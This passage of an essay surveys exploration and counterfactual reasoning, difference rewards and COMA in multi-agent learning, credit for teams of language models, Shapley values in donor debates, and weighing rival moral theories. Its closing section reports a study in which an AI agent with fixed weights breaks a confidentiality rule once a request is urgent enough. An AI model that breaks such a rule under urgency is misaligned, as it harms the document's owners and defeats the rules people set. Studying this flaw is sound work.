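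Exploration uses trembles for learning. Selten's trembles can be arbitrarily small because Ben only has to reason about them. But Ann has to learn from hers, and if she explored on one day in a hundred, she would stay at home less than twice a year. If she explored less and less often, she might never learn anything reliable.

A random act also doesn't always have the same effect as the same act done habitually. One random theft tells the would-be security guard little about life as a known thief. Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the predictor foresees the agent's habits but not its random choices. An agent that habitually takes both boxes gets 1,000 dollars, and when it explores by taking one box, it finds the box empty. An agent that habitually takes one box gets a million, and when it explores by taking both, it gets 1,001,000. Each agent learns that taking both boxes pays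 1,000 dollars more than taking one. Exploration therefore measures the causal stakes of the act but not the much larger stakes of the habit.

### Is exploration a hack?

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), a post on an online research forum, starts from the failure of exploration against such predictors. It discusses letting the agent explore at an early stage of its reasoning instead. But by the later stages, the agent knows whether it is exploring, and the acts it won't do have probability zero again. In the post's test for proposed solutions, an agent gets a clue that may tell it whether it is about to explore, then forecasts what would follow from each act. It usually does the act with the best forecast, but occasionally does a random one. The score depends on how well the agent does and on how accurate its forecast was for the act it did, but nobody can check its forecasts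 for the other acts.

In the discussion below, one reader called exploration a hack and wrote that "trembling hand shouldn't be required for good decisions". The reader argued that an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, because it might still find a good argument for any of its options, and that a proper theory would use this natural uncertainty. Someone else asked why, in that case, nearly every good method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts involves trying machines that look bad. The answer was that a gambler who will play many rounds can use what a bad machine teaches them. A one-time decision has no later rounds, so the random act serves only to keep the probabilities away from zero. Another participant agreed that exploration was a hack but was happy to rely on it for now, since where the uncertainty comes from and what the right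 counterfactuals are seemed to be separate questions.

This last point seems right. The reader's natural uncertainty would make the expected levels well defined, but the cosmic ray also made them well defined, and the answers were still bad. That uncertainty also ends when the agent finishes thinking, which is when the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong.

Game theorists had already found a way to do without real slips. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) gave perfect and proper equilibrium a foundation in the theory of individual choice by letting a player hold beliefs in ranked layers. The first layer describes what the player expects, the second what the player would believe if the first turned out to be wrong, and so on. An agent could apply the same method to its own choices. It could be certain in the first layer that it will take the ten, and believe in the second that if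 it took the five it would have five dollars. It could then evaluate taking the five without dividing by zero or ever choosing at random. But the second layer could just as well contain the belief that anyone who takes the five must have gone mad, and the formal theory gives no reason to choose one belief over the other.

A later proposal for what the second layer should contain is that, if the agent took the five, it would turn out to have had different code all along. This is at least logically possible, whereas the same code giving a different answer is not, and it blocks the misleading proof, which relied on the agent's actual code. One objection is that the world might have to be very different for the agent to have had that other code. Suppose an agent has gone left a hundred times and got 10 each time, and now considers going right, which in fact yields 5. It has to imagine a program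 that would go right despite that record. If such programs exist mainly in worlds where going right yields 100, the agent will expect 100 and go right.

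## From 1999: Measuring one agent's contribution to a team

Learning by trial and error is harder for an agent that works in a team. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an act, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat acts that brought high rewards. The simplest way to train a team is to give every member the team's score as its reward. But one agent's good act often coincides with other agents' bad ones, which lower its reward. If 168 agents each add an independent and equally variable amount to the score, each agent's own acts account for 1/168 of the variation in its reward, or 0.6 percent, and the rest is noise from its teammates.

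Rewarding each agent for its own results removes much of the noise but can put the agents in conflict. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer describe two routers, each with one packet of data to send. A shared link has a total cost of 1 if one packet uses it and 8 if both do, and each router also has a private link with a cost of 2. The shared link has the lower cost for either router if the other doesn't use it. But if both use it, their total cost is 8, compared with 4 if both use their private links. In simulations of larger networks, sending every packet by its own lowest-cost path led to a cost per packet up to 32 percent higher than with Wolpert and Tumer's alternative.

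### The difference reward

The alternative pays each agent for the difference it made. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, take the team's score and subtract what the score would be if the agent had done some default act and everyone else had done the same as before. If the agent did a, the others did b, and the default is c, then

difference reward = V(a, b) − V(c, b)

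Wolpert and colleagues named it the "wonderful life" reward, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees his town as it would have been without him. The subtracted term doesn't depend on a, so anything the agent does to raise its difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. Much of what the other agents do affects both terms and cancels out, so the difference reward is less noisy.

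The default changes the size of the reward. Suppose the villagers' score is the sum of the three values, and Ben and Cal are at home. The score is then 0 if Ann goes to the bridge, 30 if she goes to the river and 10 if she stays at home. Her difference rewards are:

| Default act | Ann at the bridge | Ann at the river | Ann at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| River | −30 | 0 | −20 |
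| Home | −10 | 20 | 0 |

Ann's contribution for the same day at the river is 30, 0 or 20, depending on the default. But the gap between her best and worst acts is 30 in every row, and that gap is the stakes of the sum with the others fixed. So the default matters a great deal in deciding how much to thank Ann, but makes no difference to her choice of where to go.

### A crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the difference reward on 168 simulated agents that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. In one version, a night with y visitors added y × e^(−y/6) to the score, which is highest when y is 6. The total is highest, at about 13.2, when six of the nights have six visitors each and the other 132 agents all go on the seventh. An even spread of 24 agents a night gives only 3.1.

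The agents reached the best total with the difference reward, where the default was to attend on no night. A seventh visitor on a good night would have received about −0.03, and one more person in the crowd almost 0, so nobody in the crowd had a reason to leave it. The agents also reached the best total when each received the whole bar's score, but that took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When each agent received an equal share of its own night's score, the total was poor and got worse as the agents learned. An equal share is largest on the emptiest night, so agents leave the crowd and lower the scores of the good nights.

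The difference reward works less well when agents respond to one another. In a second experiment, each "leader" had two followers who always went to the bar on the same night. The calculation removed the leader but left the followers where they were, although they would never have gone there without the leader. Wolpert and colleagues chose payoffs so that leaders who maximised this reward drove the team's score to its minimum. They then had the program put agents whose choices had been correlated into groups of three and reward each group as if it were one agent, and the score jumped to its best level.

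The village has the same problem when Ben can see Ann, because he would take her place at the river.

### The agent's own average as the default

Designers can avoid choosing a default by comparing an act with what the agent does on average. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this version the "aristocrat" utility and finds it easier to learn from than the wonderful life reward, though harder to calculate. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) made the same comparison practical for large neural networks with a method called COMA.

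During training, COMA uses an extra network, the critic, which learns to predict the team's future reward Q from the state of the game and everyone's current acts. If π(a′) is the probability that the agent would do a′, then

advantage of a = Q(a, b) − sum over a′ of π(a′) × Q(a′, b)

COMA holds the other agents' current acts fixed but lets their later acts change in response, because Q covers everything up to the end of the game.

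Suppose Ann goes to the bridge with probability 0.1, to the river with 0.8 and stays at home with 0.1, while Ben and Cal are at home. Treat the day's score as Q. Her average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 25, so the river has an advantage of 5, home −15 and the bridge −25. If she always went to the river, her average would be 30 and the river's advantage would be 0. An agent that reliably makes the best choice gets an advantage of zero, however much the team depends on it. This is useful in training, since such an agent has nothing left to learn, but advantage would be a poor basis for paying people according to their contribution.

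Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft. Each program controlled one unit and could see only as far as its weapon reached. The game couldn't be rewound, so nobody could calculate difference rewards by rerunning a battle with a different act. The table gives the percentage of battles won after training.

| Team | Independent learners, better version | Critic with a common baseline | COMA | Hand-written script |
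|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The comparison with the common baseline is the most informative because that method also uses a critic. It subtracts the reward the team could expect before anyone acted, so an agent still gets credit for its teammates' luck. COMA did better on all four teams, although the margins of error overlap on every team except the wraiths. On the last team, a script that told the units to advance and attack one enemy at a time beat every learned method.

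### Teams of language models

Researchers now train teams of language models in similar ways. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which each member answers a question and a router then picks one answer to submit. Only the submitted answer earns a reward. Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picked is simple but misleading, as an example with two agents shows. The router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8, and a correct answer is worth 1. Agent 1's contribution is the expected reward with both agents minus the reward with agent 2 alone.

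| Who is right | Agent 1's average pay if only the picked agent earns | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both are right, agent 1 earns 0.8 for taking a place that agent 2 would have filled equally well. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, the error in this rule comes from the reward an agent takes from its competitors.

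They consider two defaults. One removes the agent and lets the router choose among the rest. The other, like COMA, leaves the agent in place and averages over the answers it might have given. The second can be used for any team, but removal makes no sense if, for example, a solver can't start without a planner. In either case, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer doesn't change the average direction of learning, so the only possible benefit is less noise.

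The benefit should therefore grow with the size of the team, and the experiments fit this. The agents were copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and practised on school mathematics problems. For one kind of agent, the removal signal before training had 41 percent as much noise as the shared reward in a team of three, and 9 percent as much in a team of nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on the removal signal beat matched agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward lost more than 5 percentage points of accuracy during training, while none of those trained on the removal signal did. With each signal at its best learning rate, the removal signal's advantage was 5.5 points, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 20. In teams of three, the shared reward did at least as well as the alternatives.

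The test covered one model and one training dataset, and the nine agents never saw each other's work. The router also picked answers at random, which removes the error in rewarding only the picked agent. Rewarding only that agent did nearly as well as the removal signal here, but it could do worse with a router that evaluates the answers.

Holding the others' acts fixed makes less sense when one model reads what another has written. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train pairs in which one model thinks about a problem and the other solves it. They measure an agent's contribution by comparing the result with what happens when that agent is missing. The method often helped, but the gains varied between models and datasets. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses an advantage that teams of language models have over StarCraft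 agents. If the written record contains everything that affects what happens next, a designer can change one message, let the later agents continue from there, and observe their responses directly, whereas COMA's critic has to predict them.

### Averaging over orders of joining

Contributions measured one agent at a time don't always add up to what the team achieved. If all three villagers are at the bridge, removing any one of them loses 90, so their contributions total 270 for a bridge worth 90. If two people watch the river, removing either one loses nothing, so their contributions total 0 even though Watch is at 30.

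Lloyd Shapley had found a way of dividing the total in 1953, as Hart (2008) recounts in *Shapley Value*. The members of a group join one at a time, in every possible order, and each member's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when she joins. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Write v(S) for what a set of people S can achieve, s for the number of people in S and n for the number in the whole group. Then

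Shapley value of i = sum over every S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For the village, let v(S) be the highest level of a value that the members of S can reach if nobody else does anything for it. Three people can join in six different orders. Ann joins first in two of them, second in two and last in two.

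| Value | Gain if Ann joins first | If she joins second | If she joins last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Watch | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Promise | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If Ann joins first, Ben and Cal do nothing, as on the original day, and her gains are the stakes with the others fixed. If she joins last, they are already doing their best for the value, and her gains are the stakes with the others coordinated. If she joins second, only one of them is helping. The Shapley value averages her gains over these rules for what the others do, with equal weight on each of her three positions. The weights don't depend on how likely each case is. A third of the weight goes to the case in which Ben and Cal are already working on the bridge, even though Cal will never work on it.

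The case for the formula is that it alone meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, a person who never adds anything gets nothing, and a person's shares in two separate projects add up to her share in both together. But Shapley values add up correctly only for the whole group. Ann and Ben each have 30 for Bridge, yet they could achieve nothing there without Cal. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents affect one another's usefulness, no single number per agent can give the right total for every smaller group.

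### Newton, Leibniz and three vaccines

Since 2019, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, have argued about whether donors should use Shapley values. Some of them are unhappy with the usual method, which is to ask what would have happened without the donor. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* illustrates why with an example credited to Nuño Sempere. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other. By the usual method, neither made any difference, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half the value of calculus.

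Supporters of Shapley values also argue that the usual method can lead donors to worse choices. Suppose two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each compares 15 with 10 and joins in. Together they achieve 15 when they could have achieved 20. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who go by Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

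This is Regan's two-button puzzle with donations in place of button presses, and Shapley values solve it only if both donors are still deciding. If the first has already paid into the joint project, the second can add 15 by completing it or 10 by giving elsewhere. If she still credits herself with only 7.5 for completing it, she will give elsewhere, and the first donor's money will be wasted. In the discussion of Manheim's post, both sides accept some version of Toby Ord's suggestion that Shapley values should apply only to decisions that are still "live". If the first payment is treated as settled, the second donor is the only player left, and her Shapley value for completing the project is the full 15.

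In Manheim's own example, three teams are each trying to develop a vaccine, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed. Adding up the three teams gives 37.5 percent of the value of a vaccine, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. Manheim argued that funders who reason this way will invest too little.

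One reader replied that 12.5 percent is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will try. The first team to try adds 50 percentage points to the chance of a vaccine, the second adds 25 and the third 12.5, for a total of 87.5. If the other teams are still deciding, perhaps by the same reasoning, a team can't assume that both will go ahead, so its expected contribution is higher. The mistake in Manheim's example is to give all three teams the figure for the last one.

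The same reader added that teams with the same aims can meet and decide how many should try. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

One or two teams should try. But when all three are counted, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs. If every team with a positive Shapley value goes ahead, all three will try, and they will achieve a total of 1 instead of 2. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that a positive value shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, and that funders would also compare it with other uses of the money. That would make the rule less wasteful, but funders would still need to know how many teams to fund, which the table shows directly.

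Manheim replied that funders often can't plan together, and that they react to one another year after year. He objected to GiveWell's practice of giving itself less credit when its grants displace other funders' money, because he thought it encouraged donors to manoeuvre other people into paying. GiveWell's deduction is sound as a forecast for a single grant. But if other funders learn that GiveWell gives less whenever they give more, they may change their own plans, and GiveWell then has to evaluate its policy as well as each grant. To do that, it needs a better account of how other funders respond, which an average over orders of joining doesn't provide.

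Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for this purpose and turned to Regan's work on co-operation. He still thought it unhelpful to tell people to "just model counterfactuals better", since this amounts to telling them to get the right answer. He has a point, because the hard part is predicting what others will do. Several readers recommended Parfit's cases about groups, but in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit withdrew his claim that we should sometimes appeal to the effects of what people do together, and wrote that "the mistake was mine".

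### What to do and whom to thank

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number to answer two questions. Someone deciding what to do needs to know how the outcome depends on her act, given the best forecast of what everyone else will do. Shapley values don't help her with this. Everyone's Shapley values sum to the total value, so a group that wants to maximise the sum can maximise the total directly. A person who maximises her own share may do redundant work to get it. For example, if Leibniz had known that Newton was about to publish calculus, he could still have claimed half the credit by writing it out again.

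Someone dividing a prize for calculus has the opposite problem, because the work is finished and knowing that neither inventor made a difference doesn't help divide the money. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar case in a team of language models that search for errors. Two members report the same true finding, and a third makes only false claims. Rewarding members for their own success gives both reporters full credit for one finding, and rewarding everyone with the team's score gives the third member as much as the others. Shapley values split the credit for the finding between the two reporters and penalize each member for its own false claims.

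Even for dividing credit, somebody has to decide who counts as a separate contributor. If Ben and Cal share a house and the village treats them as one household, there are only two orders of joining, and Ann's Shapley value rises from 30 to 45 for Bridge and from 10 to 15 for Watch, although what the three people can do hasn't changed.

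## From 2000: Weighing rival values by what a choice can do for them

Shapley values divide the credit for one value among several people. Someone who is unsure which of several values is right has to compare the values with one another instead. Moral philosophers usually treat this as uncertainty between moral theories, and their most popular advice is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an act is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. If Vᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of act a according to theory i, then

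expected choiceworthiness of a = sum over i of P(theory i) × Vᵢ(a)

But a theory's numbers have no fixed unit. Multiplying them all by 1,000 leaves the theory's advice unchanged, yet makes the theory count 1,000 times as much in the sum. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out that if we scale the two theories to agree about worlds with one person, the total theory settles almost every choice in a world of billions, even for someone who thinks it unlikely to be true. If we scale them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average theory settles almost every choice.

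If a person avoids the problem by following the theory she finds most credible, a theory with 51 percent of her credence will always determine what she does, even when the choice is trivial under that theory and a matter of life and death under the other.

### Equal ranges

Ted Lockhart proposed a common scale in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). In each choice, every theory's best available act counts as equally good, and every theory's worst as equally bad. The exception is a theory that ranks all the acts equally, since it has no range to adjust. In effect, Lockhart divides each theory's numbers by its stakes.

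Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that Lockhart's adjustment treats theories equally even when more is at stake under one than another. Telling a lie may be a small matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a follower of Kant, but the adjustment makes it equally grave for both. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, added that the rule can recommend a dominated course of action, one that is worse than some available alternative according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

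*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a case of this kind. A woman has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an article that will raise her credence in one of them to, say, 60 percent, but she doesn't know which. Afterwards she will choose between a safe act, worth 4 on both theories, and a partisan act, worth 5 on the theory the article supported and 1 on the other. With only two acts, Lockhart's rule gives the act that is better on a theory a 1 on that theory and the other act a 0. She therefore follows the more credible theory and chooses the partisan act whichever way the article goes. But before she reads it, that plan is worth an expected 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, while always choosing the safe act would give her 4 on each.

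### Equal say

Measuring the spread another way doesn't help here, because two acts have only one gap between them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure each theory's spread across all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely she would have thought them before she had any evidence. Some choices can then matter more than others under the same theory. But people rarely know where an act stands among all possible acts. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the probabilities she had at the start.

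Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prefer variance to range. The variance of a theory is the average squared distance of its numbers from their mean. In their example, Sophie has 99 percent credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If we give both theories the same range, a lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Giving them equal variance instead reduces the weight of the second theory, which has a large variance for its range because it places nearly every act at one end of its scale or the other.

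The paper offers two arguments that equal variance gives theories equal influence. One treats the numbers a theory assigns to acts as the coordinates of a point. A theory that gives every act the same number has no influence, so a theory's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. For a given number of acts, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other definitions of distance lead to other methods, including equal ranges, and the paper concedes that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right definition.

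The other argument extends Penrose's idea of voting power from voters to theories:

1. Suppose a person becomes slightly more confident in a theory. The chance that this reverses her choice between two acts is proportional to the gap the theory sees between them.
2. If it does reverse her choice, the theory's gain is the gap itself.
3. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap.
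4. The average squared gap between pairs of acts is twice the variance, so theories with equal variance gain equally from a little extra credence.

Without the second step, the argument would favour equalising the average gap instead. Like Penrose, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assume that almost nothing is known about what else affects the decision. Their argument therefore has the same limit as his, and suits weights set in advance better than a choice already at hand.

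### Three ways to scale a value over policies

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* measures spread over the policies open to the agent. In Gustafsson's case, this means comparing whole plans under each theory. With equal credence in the two theories, the plan of always choosing the safe act ranks highest. Gustafsson objects that the woman's choice after reading the article then depends on options that are no longer open to her.

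The post compares several methods, of which three matter most here:

- Min-max divides a value by the gap between its best and worst policies, which is its stakes.
- Mean-max divides it by the gap between its best policy and the average policy.
- Variance normalisation divides it by its standard deviation across the policies.

Armstrong tests whether the weights change when they shouldn't, for example by adding a duplicate policy. Suppose Ben and Cal stay at home whatever Ann does, and two equally good paths lead to the river. If Ann lists the paths separately, Watch has levels 0, 30, 30 and 0 instead of 0, 30 and 0, while Promise gets an extra 0.

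The other test adds a distinction that everyone agrees is irrelevant. Suppose half of all days are wet and half are dry. The river needs watching only on wet days, and Ann's promise covers only dry ones. On wet mornings she meets either a tall dog or a short one, with equal probability, and she can now have a separate plan for each dog. Many of the new policies mix good and bad plans for the river, so the levels of Watch lie closer to their average. The table shows how many points of Watch count as much as one point of Promise when all policies are weighted equally.

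| Method | At first | With two paths | With two dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean-max | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Variance | 3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Only min-max passes both tests. Armstrong calls it the dumbest of the methods but concludes it has the best formal properties. He still finds mean-max more appealing, since an agent with a single goal has to get from a random policy to the best one. It isn't clear why the worst policy should matter, and counting it might leave the agent open to extortion. One reader noted that an agent usually can't list all its policies, and that variance is probably the easiest measure to estimate from a sample.

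### Values that drop out

Armstrong sensibly excludes values that the agent cannot affect, since they give no reason to prefer one policy to another, but the rule for weighting the others then determines the choice of policy. The table shows the weight of one point of each value under min-max when Ann chooses among the bridge, the river and home.

| Rule for the others | Bridge | Watch | Promise |
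|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | dropped | 1/30 | 1/10 |
| Coordinated | 1/90 | dropped | 1/10 |
| Responding, Ben sees Ann | dropped | dropped | 1/10 |

If Ben responds to what he sees, only Promise is left and Ann should stay at home, even if she is nearly certain that Promise is worthless. This is harmless as long as Watch doesn't depend on her. But if Ben fails to turn up 1 percent of the time, Watch has stakes of 0.3. Min-max scales this gap to the same size as the gap for Promise, so if Ann has 60 percent credence in Watch and 40 percent in Promise, she should go to the river and break her promise to cover the 1 percent chance that Ben doesn't turn up.

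So the weight of Watch jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as Ben becomes slightly unreliable. A measure of spread across many choices would avoid the jump, because a single day when Watch hardly depended on Ann would have little effect on the measure.

### Multiplying and dividing

The sum for expected choiceworthiness multiplies by the stakes, which gives a high-stakes value more influence, whereas min-max divides by them, so each point of a high-stakes value counts for less.

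With the others coordinated, the stakes are 90 for Bridge and 10 for Promise. Suppose Ann divides her credence between these two values. If she uses the original points, she should go to the bridge when her credence in Bridge is above 10 percent. After min-max, it has to be above 50 percent. Now suppose she keeps these weights for a smaller choice, between repairs that would add 20 points to Bridge and a favour that would add 5 to Promise. With equal credence in the two values, she should choose the repairs if she uses the original points. After min-max, the repairs are worth 20/90, or 0.22, and the favour 5/10, or 0.5, so she should do the favour.

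In the smaller choice, stakes count in both ways. We divide by how much Ann could do for a value overall and multiply by how much she could do for it now. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do something similar when they measure spread across all choices, which is why a lie can still be a grave matter for the follower of Kant.

Whether to divide depends on whether the values already share a unit. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* describes a woman who is sure that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty matters too. If her theories agree completely about pleasure, a unit of pleasure is worth the same in each, which also fixes the scale for beauty. Scaling her theories to equal ranges would discard a comparison she already has. If the village's points share a unit in the same way, Ann should use them without dividing.

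Using the original numbers is also risky, since a theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice even when someone has very little credence in it. In another example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, someone has 0.0001 percent credence that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life counts the same on all her theories, using the original numbers implies that she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

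### Remote possibilities

In the comments on Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that min-max lets very remote possibilities determine what people do. In the village, one point of Bridge gets a weight of 1/90 only because of a day on which Cal goes to work, which he never would. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker whose choice shows how much a useless option can matter. He is unsure whether animals count morally and has four applications.

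| Proposal | If all sentient creatures count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat proposal, both theories have a range of 10. If the grant-maker has equal credence in them, min-max favours eradicating the disease. The rat proposal raises the first theory's range to 70, so each of its points counts for one-seventh as much, and min-max now favours the cash. Adding a proposal that no sensible person would fund has changed which of the others gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring spread only among options that no other option beats on one theory without doing worse on another. This would exclude the rat proposal, but not the day when Cal goes to work.

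Christiano proposed weighting theories so that one dollar is worth the same under each. Because money hardly matters under some theories, he suggested using a small share of everything a person owns instead. Armstrong replied that the value of one more dollar reflects only a theory's local properties, so two very similar theories could get very different weights. He added that min-max uses the expected level under each policy rather than the best imaginable outcome, which makes remote possibilities less of a problem than they might seem. Christiano answered that most real decisions make only small changes, so it is not unreasonable to base the weights on them.

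Christiano later found a mistake in his proposal, which makes an extra dollar worth the same to every theory. Suppose a theory has diminishing returns, so that an extra dollar is worth about 1/50 of a point when the theory has 50 dollars to spend and 1/10 when it has 10. If its budget shrinks from 50 dollars to 10, an extra dollar becomes worth five times as many points, so the proposal cuts the weight of each point to a fifth. The theory then gets even less money, which reduces its weight again, until it has nothing. Christiano still thought his method reasonable for learning what someone values, but not for moral uncertainty.

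### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ask what theories would agree to if they could bargain like people. They use an extension of Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which chooses the act a that maximises

product over i of (Vᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^P(theory i)

Here dᵢ is the level that theory i would get if the bargaining failed. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by 1,000 multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same and the theories don't need a common scale. Choosing dᵢ is hard because the bargaining is hypothetical, so its failure has no real outcome to measure. For example, dᵢ could be the worst result available to each theory, or the average result of a lottery that picks a theory according to its credence.

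Bargaining can still take account of stakes. Jenny, for example, has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and she faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people.

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
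| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If each theory's level is −10 when bargaining fails, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk. This follows each theory on the choice where its scores for the options differ more, by 19 points rather than 1. Both differences are on the same theory's scale, so comparing them doesn't require a unit that both theories share.

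But if Jenny treats the choices separately, under bargaining she should toss a fair coin for each, which gives an expected level of 0 on both theories instead of 9. Nobody can plan a whole life as a single decision, so this is a serious weakness. Bargaining also gives a donor torn between two charities a reason to split her money, as many people want to, but tossing a coin for the whole sum counts as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the coin.

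They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Bargaining's main remaining attraction is that it gives less power to theories that have tiny credence but enormous stakes. One of their examples is a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but who spends nearly all her time and money on them because about 10¹⁹ are alive. Bargaining makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, since the result depends on what each theory would get if bargaining failed.

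### Trading influence across positions

A more direct way to share influence is to divide the resources. In Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, one plausible response for a donor who favours two causes is to give 60 percent of her money to global health and 40 percent to future generations. Theories that each control a share could then trade, giving each more influence where it has more at stake.

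Suppose a person doesn't yet know how much influence she will have in life. She has equal credence in a theory on which only her own good behavior matters and one on which her total effect on the world matters. If influence follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people have far more of it than most, the least influential 75 percent of people might have only about 38 percent of the total impact. A bargain between the theories could let the first guide her if she ends up in that group and the second guide her otherwise. The first theory would then control 75 percent of what matters by its standards and the second 62 percent, compared with 50 percent each if they had an equal say everywhere.

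A similar trade is possible in the village for someone who might turn out to be Ann, Ben or Cal. Promise has no stakes in what Ben or Cal does, so it can give up all its influence over them in return for full control over what Ann does. Watch gains from this as long as its stakes are similar in all three positions.

The weak point is that nobody made the deal. Once the person knows that she is powerful, the theory about personal behaviour gives her no reason to ignore it, so she needs some other reason to keep to a plan she would have chosen earlier. The same reasoning has an odd consequence for physics. A theory that adds up all the good in the universe would have less influence in finite worlds in return for control of infinite ones. If our world turned out to be finite, that theory should count for less here, even though nobody would have found anything wrong with it.

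### When high stakes can buy an exception

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Each objective favours a different act, and its stakes are how much better that act would serve it than the other would. If a user asks an assistant to share a confidential document, the urgency of the request raises the stakes for the task, and the sensitivity of the document raises the stakes for the rule.

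They first consider an agent with fixed weights. Let t and r be the stakes of the task and the rule, and let w and x be their weights. Then

probability of doing the task = 1 / (1 + e^(x × r − w × t))

If w is above zero, the probability that the agent does the task approaches 1 as t grows, even in situations where people never want it done. Someone whose request is urgent enough will therefore get the document. In a simulation with 144 kinds of situation, the best fixed weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. When the rule had stakes of 2.5, the agent broke it more than half the time once the task's stakes exceeded 3.4. Setting w to zero removes this danger, but the agent then never does a task more than half the time, however routine it is.

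Dividing each objective by its stakes in the current situation would also prevent exceptions for urgent requests, but it would make both stakes always equal 1. The agent would then do the task with the same probability whether the document was a lunch menu or a medical record.

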